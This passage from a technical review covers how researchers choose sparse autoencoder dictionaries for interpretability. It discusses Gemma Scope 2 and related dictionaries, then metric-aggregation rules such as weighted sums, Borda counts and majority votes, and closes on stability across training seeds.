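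Many users never choose among the 35 candidates, because SAELens, a software library for loading and training SAEs, labels one Gemma Scope dictionary per layer and width as "canonical". This is the one with an L0 closest to 100, a convention Neuronpedia also follows. The label makes it easier for researchers to work on the same latents, but it isn't evidence that the dictionary scored best on any metric.

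### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes dictionaries for five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Besides SAEs, which reconstruct a single activation, the release includes transcoders, which predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. It also includes crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which cover several layers.

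| Type | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| SAE | Four selected layers | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m (residual stream only) | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoder | Every layer | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoder | Four selected layers | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoder | The four selected layers together | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1m | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | All layers together, two smallest models | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

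The four selected layers are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. For one combination of width and L0 in each of these groups, the release also includes dictionaries trained with other random seeds, so users can check whether a latent reappears across seeds.

All the released dictionaries use JumpReLU, again because of its slightly better trade-off. McDougall and colleagues also experimented with BatchTopK, and typically trained the multi-layer dictionaries with it before converting them to JumpReLU. They did this for an engineering reason, not because of how the latents scored. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents in each batch, which lets Google's TPU chips skip most of the calculation.

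**Control of L0.** In the first Gemma Scope, the trainers varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and accepted the L0 that resulted. In the second, they set a target $L_0^{*}$ and penalised departures from it in either direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^{*}}\,(L_0 - L_0^{*})^2$$

With a target of 50 active latents per token, the penalty is zero for a token with exactly 50 and $4\lambda$ for a token with 40 or 60, so it pushes the number toward the target from either side. An ordinary L0 penalty would be $60\lambda$ for a token with 60. For a token with 100, both penalties are $100\lambda$. Training toward a target makes it easier to compare layers or widths at nearly the same L0. In the first release, such comparisons were possible only where the L0 values happened to be close.

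**Matryoshka training.** For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind combined JumpReLU with a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found less feature absorption with this loss (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). The team relied on those published results, and its own evaluations don't include an absorption score. It also lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem for users of the release.

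**Frequent latents.** McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty to prevent latents that fire often. An aggressive version removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Their announcement doesn't explain why frequent latents are undesirable. One likely reason is readability, because the researchers found that latents that fired less often tended to have higher autointerp scores. Although this link is an inference, none of the other builders came closer to designing a dictionary around that score.

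### A different view of frequent latents

In 2025, a team in MATS, a research training programme, released Matryoshka dictionaries designed to make frequently firing latents easier to study. The team expected latents for general concepts, such as parts of speech, to fire often, and expected Matryoshka training to protect them from feature absorption. One frequently firing latent among the team's examples seems to respond, rather noisily, to prepositions and similar words.

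Each dictionary has 32,768 latents and contains nested dictionaries made up of its first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents. The smallest nested dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' original design had 2,048 latents. The team chose the two smallest sizes, 128 and 512, so that the most frequent latents would come first and be easy to find.

A latent for prepositions could easily fire on more than 10% of English tokens, so Gemma Scope 2's frequency penalty might remove it. Someone who studies grammar has a reason to prefer the MATS dictionaries, while someone who wants to read a short list of specific concepts for each token may be glad the frequent latents are gone. Removing them would tend to raise the average autointerp score, whichever the user wants.

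The MATS team did not try hard to optimise its other settings. It trained the dictionaries on 750 million tokens each, using compute left over at the end of the programme. It used BatchTopK with an L0 of 40 for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 60 for every layer of Gemma 2 9B. A single L0 for all layers is convenient but does not give equally faithful dictionaries. In Gemma 2 2B, the explained variance fell from 92% at the first layer to about 72% in the middle of the network.

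### The advice to users of Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind recommends using residual-stream dictionaries from the four selected layers to steer a model or find latents connected to a certain behaviour. It expects a width of 262,000 and an L0 of about 30 to 60 to suit most people, but says narrower dictionaries may also be useful. The technical paper gives the width of the same dictionaries as 256k; the exact number is $2^{18}$ latents.

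The advice for tracing circuits, the chains of latents through which a model reaches an answer, is instead to use transcoders with an extra linear path from input to output. This path improved transcoders in every comparison. Wider transcoders give a richer analysis, but the computing resources they need can grow so much on large models that 16,000 latents may be the better choice.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card gives slightly different advice, recommending a width of 64,000 or 256,000 with a medium L0. It notes that the best L0 may depend on the use, and refers users to Neuronpedia to see what kinds of latents each dictionary contains. The card also defines the highest L0 band as 60 to 150, while the announcement defines it as 90 to 150. Users can find the L0 of a particular dictionary in the configuration file that comes with it.

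Google DeepMind recommends about 250,000 latents and an L0 of about 50, but the reported evaluations do not explain this choice. For Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and higher L0 values gave better reconstruction, and neither width nor L0 had a significant effect on autointerp scores. Those results favor 1 million latents and an L0 of 150.

The announcement gives no reasons for the more moderate choice, but there are sensible ones. An L0 of 50 instead of 150 leaves a third as many latents for someone reading every active latent on a token. A dictionary with 262,000 latents also needs about a quarter of the memory of one with 1 million. The team may also have relied on experience, since all the example latents in the announcement come from dictionaries of the recommended kind.

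The flat autointerp scores are surprising, because in SAEBench they rose with width and tended to fall with L0. The frequency penalty might account for part of the difference. Without it, some of the extra activity at a high L0 can come from latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, and these latents tend to be harder to explain. McDougall and colleagues report no comparison with and without the penalty, so this remains a guess.

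The advice also can't be followed at every layer, because medium L0 values exist only at the four selected layers. At the others, users must choose between L0 targets of 10 and 100. They could choose 100 for detection, where Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 helped. For reading latents one by one, a target of 10 gives a shorter list, but SAEs trained on artificial data learned blended features when L0 was too small, and 10 is low enough to risk this.

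Users must also choose between a dictionary for the base model and one for the chat model. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model dictionaries raised the chat model's loss almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself, although the comparison was less favourable on explained variance. They suggested that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds a few new ones with little effect on the next token. Gemma Scope 2 nevertheless provides a chat version of every dictionary, made by training the base version further on the chat model's own responses. The chat version is the safer choice for studying chat behaviour, since similar training closed about half of the gap to the linear probe in Smith and colleagues' test on harmful requests.

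### Studies that used what was available

Many researchers who use SAEs don't train their own, so they choose from what others have released. Wu and colleagues, for example, took their steering concepts from Neuronpedia's explanations, which limited them to dictionaries that already had explanations there.

Chanin's audit of the metrics relied heavily on the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Those are the two widths available at every layer of that model. Using common dictionaries makes results easier to compare, but it also means that noise and reliability are measured mainly at a few settings. Users of a newer default, such as 262,000 latents with an L0 of 50, can't assume that the same thresholds apply.

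Kantamneni and colleagues are an exception, because they tested every Gemma Scope dictionary for their layer before choosing one. Their probes trained quickly, which made a full comparison practical. Researchers who have to pay a judge to rate thousands of steered texts have more reason to accept a default.

### Three criteria for a dictionary of output features

Some users train their own dictionaries and state how they chose among them. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE to the last matrix of a language model rather than to its activations. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the product of its row and the model's final vector. The dictionary breaks each row into a few directions, so it can show, for example, how much of the score for "bug" comes from directions related to insects and how much from those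 related to software.

They chose the width and the number of active latents $k$ using three criteria. The first was the share of the variance in the rows that the dictionary explained. The second was how often the model still ranked the same token first, and how far its probabilities moved, after they replaced the matrix with its reconstruction. The third was the share of latents that never or rarely fired. None of these criteria uses written explanations.

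The training method was developed on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and then applied to others, including two Gemma 4 models that appear in the results below. Width is given as a multiple of the length of the model's internal vector. A rare latent is one that fires on fewer than one row in 1,000.

| Language model | Width | $k$ | Variance explained | Same top token | Rare latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
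| Qwen3.5-9B | 16× | 256 | 0.761 | 0.874 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32× | 256 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 29% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16× | 128 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32× | 256 | 0.827 | 0.736 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 16× | 128 | 0.714 | 0.623 | 3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32× | 256 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 4% |

On Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the width improved fidelity but made rare latents almost five times as common. On Gemma-4-E2B, the larger dictionary explained more of the variance, but the model's top token stayed the same only about half as often as with the smaller one.

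The two measures of fidelity can diverge because a token's score depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. If $w$ is the original row, $\hat{w}$ is its reconstruction and $h$ is the model's final vector, the error in the score is

$$h \cdot (w - \hat{w})$$

Suppose $h$ has length 100 and the leftover part of the row, $w - \hat{w}$, has length 0.1. The score doesn't change if the two are perpendicular, but it changes by 10 if they point the same way, which could easily put a different token first. Explained variance is the same in both cases.

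He and colleagues used the larger setting for all eight models in their main tests, even Gemma-4-E2B, perhaps because using the same settings everywhere makes the models easier to compare. Gemma-4-E2B had the largest typical error of the eight in reconstructing the difference between two tokens' scores. They list the criteria but give no rule for weighing them when they conflict. Someone who only wanted to explain Gemma-4-E2B's predictions should have considered the smaller dictionary, because its reconstruction preserved those predictions far better.

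Their results are also a reason not to change $k$ after training. A Gemma-4-E4B dictionary trained with $k = 256$ preserved the top token 74% of the time, but only 4% of the time when they ran it with $k = 128$. For a TopK dictionary like this one, users have to choose $k$ before training or train several dictionaries with different values of $k$.

### Reconstruction, utilisation and coverage in image models

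The largest comparison of training choices among these 2026 papers is *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, networks that turn random noise into images. The SAEs cover every combination of the two models, five layers, three architectures (ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU) and five ways of preparing the activations or setting the SAE's initial bias. All have 18,432 latents.

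The sparsity of the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries was chosen through short trials, by taking the settings with the lowest reconstruction error on validation data among those with an L0 between 64 and 100. Without this limit, the least sparse dictionary would usually have had the lowest error. The rule still favours L0 values near 100, whereas TopK used a fixed $k$ of 64. The TopK dictionaries may therefore have been sparser than the others, which slightly complicates comparisons between architectures.

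Xu and colleagues then compared reconstruction with two other measures. Utilisation is the share of latents that fired at least once in the last 256,000 training tokens. Evidence coverage is the share of sampled latents that fire in at least 64 different images, which is enough for their method to identify what a latent represents. One TopK dictionary explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its latents, or about 280 of 18,432. Only 0.5% of the sampled latents fired in enough images, so the dictionary offered almost nothing to search despite its near-perfect reconstruction.

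Initialising the SAE's bias to the average activation (or a similar central point) instead of zero increased utilisation in every matched comparison. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, it also multiplied the number of searchable latents by 1.8 to 4.4 and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK SAEs already had more than 12,000 searchable latents without this change, and adding more did not consistently improve steering.

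The best architecture depended on the use. TopK with this adjusted starting point had the highest median coverage, so the researchers recommend trying it first for inspecting latents. For steering, they recommend ReLU with the bias starting at the average activation, which had the highest average score in five of six comparisons. This is surprising because ReLU had the worst reconstruction in SAEBench.

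The five-out-of-six result is weaker evidence for the steering recommendation than it appears. Two of the six comparisons reused dictionaries from another image model, so only two sets of dictionaries were involved. Each dictionary was trained with a single seed, and in one typical comparison the best ReLU dictionary scored 33.4 and the best TopK one 32.1. The researchers also chose the best steering strength separately for every test case, which raises all the scores above what a user would get with a strength fixed in advance. Their broader advice, which doesn't depend on such small gaps, is to check utilisation, coverage and the visual consistency of latents alongside reconstruction, and to test steering separately.

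### The choices compared

The table lists what each group chose and the criterion it gave. Where a group stated no reason, the criterion is marked as inferred. The last column covers only stated reasons, so readable examples may have influenced builders who didn't mention them.

| Who | When | What they chose | Criterion | Did autointerp decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | ReLU, 1 to 34 million latents | Training loss for the available compute | No |
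| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | TopK, up to 16 million latents | Reconstruction, scaling laws and direct control of L0 | No |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 2024 | JumpReLU, 16,000 to 1 million latents, several L0 values | Reconstruction at a given L0, with the final choice left to users | No, interpretability barely differed between architectures |
| SAELens "canonical" dictionaries | 2024 | One Gemma Scope dictionary per layer and width | L0 closest to 100 | No |
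| MATS team | 2025 | BatchTopK with Matryoshka, 32,768 latents, L0 of 40 or 60 | Less absorption and easier study of frequent latents | No |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma Scope dictionaries | Explanations available on Neuronpedia (inferred) | No |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma Scope, highest L0 at three widths | Detection accuracy on 113 tasks | No |
| McDougall and colleagues | 2025 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka, 16,000 to 1 million latents, target L0 of 10 to 150 | Reconstruction, less absorption and control of frequent latents | No, though they reported the scores |
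| Google DeepMind, advice to users | 2025 | About 262,000 latents, L0 of 30 to 60 | Ease of reading and cost (inferred) | No sign of it |
| He and colleagues | 2026 | TopK, width 32×, $k$ of 256 | Variance explained, preserved predictions and latent use | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, 18,432 latents, target L0 of 64 to 100 | Lowest validation error within the L0 range, then utilisation and coverage | No |

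## How to turn conflicting scores into one choice

SAEBench leaves users to combine its scores themselves, so they need a rule when different dictionaries lead on different metrics. Researchers face the same problem when they compare language models on multi-task benchmarks, and some treat each task or metric as a voter that ranks the models.

The four dictionaries below are invented to show how the rules differ. Higher is better on all three metrics. The last row, from Chanin's audit, gives the smallest difference between two single runs that noise is unlikely to explain. The sae-probes scores are for one latent.

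| Dictionary | Autointerp | sae-probes | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Minimum reliable difference | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

### Removing dominated dictionaries

A, B and C all dominate D, because each matches or beats it on every metric. Removing D doesn't require weighting the metrics. It assumes only that higher scores are better and that the three metrics cover everything the user cares about. Removing D would be a mistake if, for example, it were the only dictionary small enough for the user's hardware.

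Noise can also make a good dictionary look dominated. Here, B beats D by more than the minimum reliable difference on all three metrics, so removing D is safe. Comparing D with A alone would give a weaker reason to remove it, because A and D tie on two metrics and another run could put D slightly ahead on either.

The main limitation of this rule is that it often leaves many candidates. A, B and C each lead on one metric, so none of them dominates another. Adding metrics tends to leave even more candidates. If the metrics' rankings of 126 candidates were independent, about 5 would remain on average with two metrics, 15 with three and 31 with four. Independence is a realistic assumption for very similar dictionaries, such as Chanin's Matryoshka variants.

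### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The table shows how the winner changes with the weights.

| Weights (autointerp, sae-probes, RAVEL) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.7667 | 0.7700 | 0.7700 | B and C tie |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.7900 | 0.7875 | 0.7850 | A |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.7625 | 0.7700 | 0.7675 | B |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.7475 | 0.7525 | 0.7575 | C |

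Each dictionary has the highest weighted sum when the metric it leads on gets half the weight. B beats C whenever RAVEL's weight is below one third. A weighted sum therefore works only if the user knows how much of the RAVEL score they would give up for a given gain in the autointerp score.

Equal weights don't avoid this judgment, because their effect depends on the scale of each metric. Suppose the user rescales each metric so that the worst of the three dictionaries gets 0 and the best gets 1. The totals are 1.00 for A, 1.67 for B and 1.50 for C, so B wins. If the user instead divides each score by its metric's minimum reliable difference, C wins, because its RAVEL lead over B is five times that minimum. But this method gives the most weight to the most precise metric, which may not be the one that matters most to the user.

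A weighted sum also lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. In *Vote'n'Rank*, a set of voting rules for benchmarks, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) question whether this is reasonable. It isn't if the user needs a minimum score on both metrics. Suppose three dictionaries score (0.90, 0.60), (0.60, 0.90) and (0.74, 0.74). Only the third scores at least 0.70 on both metrics, but it can't win under any weights that sum to 1, because its weighted sum is always 0.74 and at least one of the others always reaches 0.75.

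### Adding up ranks

Ranks remove the problem of scale. The Borda rule gives points by position, here 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third:

| Dictionary | Autointerp | sae-probes | RAVEL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

B wins, but only because its autointerp score is 0.01 higher than C's, which is less than the minimum reliable difference of 0.016. If the user counts this as a tie, B and C each get half a point on autointerp and finish with 3.5. If another run put C ahead on autointerp, C would win by 4 points to 3.

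Counting small differences as ties can make the ranking inconsistent. C's autointerp score is within 0.016 of both B's and D's, so C ties with both, but B clearly beats D with a lead of 0.02. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) describes a rule that avoids this inconsistency by sorting scores into bins one percentage point wide and giving every method in a bin the same rank. But the result depends on where the bins begin. With bins of 0.02 starting at 0.82, C and D would share a bin and B would be in the next one, even though B and C differ by only 0.01. Running autointerp three times on each dictionary is a better solution, because it lowers the threshold for a tie to about 0.009.

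Borda totals also depend on which other dictionaries are in the comparison. Suppose we add an invented dictionary E, with scores of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.71. C beats E on every metric, so nobody would choose E. But E ranks between C and B on RAVEL, which moves B down a place. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and B and C still tie on autointerp, C now wins by 6.5 to 5.5.

Removing dominated dictionaries first would exclude E, but adding an undominated dictionary can change the result in the same way. *Beyond Arrow* showed this problem on a large benchmark of exam questions. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models by their average position on accuracy, response time and output length. Adding a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 exam subjects.

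Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from the GLUE language benchmark and added the others one at a time. Under the Borda rule, the order of the original two changed about eight times on average. Under the average score it never changed, because adding a system doesn't affect the others' scores. Lists of SAEs are especially vulnerable to this problem with the Borda rule because they often include many versions of one design. If several slightly worse copies of C ranked between C and B on RAVEL, each would help C.

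### Majority votes

A majority vote compares dictionaries two at a time, and the one that leads on more metrics wins, so adding E can't affect the result between B and C. With the given scores, B beats both A and C by two metrics to one. If B and C tie on autointerp, each leads on one metric and the vote is a draw.

Majority voting among metrics can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another and there is no winner. On formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. They searched through groups of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are therefore easy to find, although a particular set of metrics may have none.

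Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, proves that changing the voting rule can't fix every problem of this kind. With three or more candidates and at least two metrics, no rule based only on rankings can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- It puts the candidates in a consistent order, without cycles.
- If every metric prefers one candidate to another, so does the final ranking.
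- No single metric always decides the result.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how the metrics rank those two.

But real metrics don't produce every possible set of rankings. Majority voting works well when the candidates can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one candidate highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of language models and metrics, and 1,426 of them had this property in all 57 subjects. The invented example also has it when the candidates are in the order A, B, C. Autointerp is highest at A, sae-probes at B and RAVEL at C, so B wins because it is in the middle.

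Dictionaries that differ only in L0 may come close to this pattern, since in SAEBench autointerp tended to be best at a low L0, sparse probing at a moderate L0 and RAVEL at a high L0. If the pattern holds, and there are an odd number of metrics and no ties, the majority winner is the dictionary that scores best on the metric whose best L0 is the median. If the user added absorption and reconstruction, which are both better at a high L0, the winner would probably have a higher L0.

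### Which metrics to count

The result of every rule so far depends on which metrics the user includes. Dehghani and colleagues showed how much this can matter, using the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, another language benchmark, which has eight tasks. When they averaged the scores over each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, depending on the set. They conclude that a method can look superior partly because the benchmark happened to include tasks that suited it.

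Near-duplicate metrics have a similar effect. If the user adds the older sparse probing test, which measures much the same quality as sae-probes, and it ranks A, B and C in the same order, the Borda tie at 3.5 becomes a 5.5 to 4.5 win for B. Rofin and colleagues suggest grouping related tasks and giving each group the same total weight. Counting the two probing tests at half weight each restores the tie. The user still has to decide which metrics belong together, which is easy for two probing tests but less clear for absorption and sparse probing.

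### Setting a floor

A user can also set a minimum score on some metrics and, among the dictionaries that pass, choose the one that scores highest on another metric. SAEBench chooses the settings for its unlearning test this way.

Suppose a company wants to detect refund requests, and its staff need explanations good enough to check why the system flagged a message. It might require an autointerp score of at least 0.80, then choose the remaining dictionary with the highest sae-probes score, which is B. Adding another dictionary can't change the order of B and C, because the rule uses their scores, not their ranks. The company needs to know what autointerp score is good enough, but not how much of one score is worth giving up for more of the other.

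A small difference in score can change the choice when a dictionary is near the floor. If the company required 0.84 and B's true score were also 0.84, B would fail about half of single runs. In those cases the company would choose A, the worst of the three at detection. A floor is easiest to defend when it comes from a real requirement, such as how often staff can tolerate a wrong explanation. It also makes sense to repeat the evaluation for any dictionary that scores close to the floor, and to reject it only if it falls clearly short.

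A dictionary also gains nothing by scoring above a floor. With a floor of 0.80 on autointerp, the company would choose a dictionary that scores 0.80 on autointerp and 0.771 on sae-probes over one that scores 0.86 and 0.770, even though the difference on sae-probes is within the noise. In such cases, it can treat the two as tied on detection and choose the one with the higher autointerp score.

### Letting the task decide

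In this example, the choice is much easier when the user has one main task. Someone who wants to read explanations of latents should choose A, whose autointerp lead of 0.02 over B is larger than the noise. Someone who wants to detect concepts should choose B, which leads C by 0.01 on sae-probes. Someone who wants to edit facts should choose C, which leads B by 0.02 on RAVEL. None of them has to break the tie between B and C, which came from adding scores that matter for different tasks.

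This assumes that the metric predicts performance on the task. The refund requests may not resemble any of the 113 sae-probes tasks, so the company should compare at least B and C on its own labelled messages before deciding. None of the three metrics closely matches steering, so the user would do better to test latents from all three dictionaries.

Users with several tasks can keep several dictionaries, for example B for detecting refund requests and A for exploring what else customers complain about. This avoids having to compromise on one dictionary, but each dictionary needs its own memory and explanations. The company also can't use A's explanations to check a message that a latent in B flagged.

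### Stability across training seeds

None of the three scores measures whether training the same dictionary again would produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time.

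Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They also trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, and about 35% of a typical SAE's latents did not appear in any of the other eight. Gerasimov and colleagues found closer agreement, but they used GPT-2 and a less strict test.

Good scores on other metrics don't guarantee stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared BatchTopK dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to those of the 500-million-token dictionary, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

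Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, compared several training methods by their agreement across three seeds. Direction agreement is the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. Activation agreement is the average correlation between the activations of paired latents. Usable latents are those that are neither dead nor near-duplicates. These results are for GPT-2 small, with about 12,000 latents and an L0 of about 64:

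| Method | Explained variance | Direction agreement | Activation agreement | Usable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 84% |
| TopK | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 99% |
| Matryoshka | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 75% |
| ConSDL | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

ConSDL, the paper's own method, replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructs best, but its paired latents often fire on different inputs. Its direction agreement is high partly because when both runs contain many copies of a direction, each copy easily has a close match in the other run. Matryoshka has the lowest direction agreement, although it had the least feature absorption in SAEBench, so stability can also conflict with the other criteria.

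The comparison somewhat favours ConSDL and ReLU. For these two, Choi and colleagues chose among settings near the target L0 by multiplying direction agreement by the share of usable latents, while they set L0 directly for the other methods. They also tested only small language models and don't claim that the advantage holds for models with billions of parameters.

### Whether stability is evidence of quality

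There is some evidence that dictionaries that are stable across seeds are better. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had higher detection scores on average. Choi and colleagues used artificial data with known features and found a correlation of 0.90 between direction agreement across seeds and how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. For activations, the correlation was 0.99.

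These correlations may overstate how useful stability is for choosing a dictionary. They combine results from 16 kinds of artificial data, some much harder than others. Most methods recover the features and agree across seeds on easy data but do neither on hard data. This alone would produce a high correlation, even if stability were no help in identifying the best method for any one kind of data. A user choosing a dictionary for one language model needs to compare methods on the same data.

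Repeated runs can also produce the same wrong features. Principal component analysis gives nearly the same directions each time it is run on the same data, but this doesn't make them the model's true features. Feature absorption could be just as repeatable, because it lowers the training loss and so training favors it in every run. Stability also had little connection with detection in Choi and colleagues' tests. On GPT-2 with an L0 of about 128, the best single latent scored an average AUC of 0.74 for ConSDL and 0.75 for TopK, even though ConSDL was more stable.

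A dictionary with low stability can still be good. Suppose a model has 40,000 equally useful features and each dictionary has room for 10,000. Two runs could each learn 10,000 true features and share only a quarter of them. Paulo and Belrose found good latents in one run that had no close match in the other. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 on detection.

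Two runs can also describe the same information with different directions, as you can give a position on a map by north and east or by north-east and south-east. *Diminishing Returns* interprets the work of Gerasimov and colleagues this way, because the unstable latents in that study lay in groups of directions that did reappear across seeds.

Stability across seeds is mainly evidence of repeatability, and how much it should count depends on the task. A company that trains one refund detector and keeps using it doesn't need another seed to give the same latents. Someone looking for new concepts may benefit from several unstable dictionaries, because each one contains latents that the others miss. But a researcher who claims that a model has a particular feature should check that the feature doesn't depend on the seed.

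For this purpose, it is better to check whether the latents behind the claim reappear in dictionaries trained from different seeds than to choose the dictionary with the highest average stability. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as width or the number of active latents rose, so choosing by the average would favour narrow, sparse dictionaries. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so two of its dictionaries may agree more than independently trained ones would. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, so users can run the check for some settings without new training.
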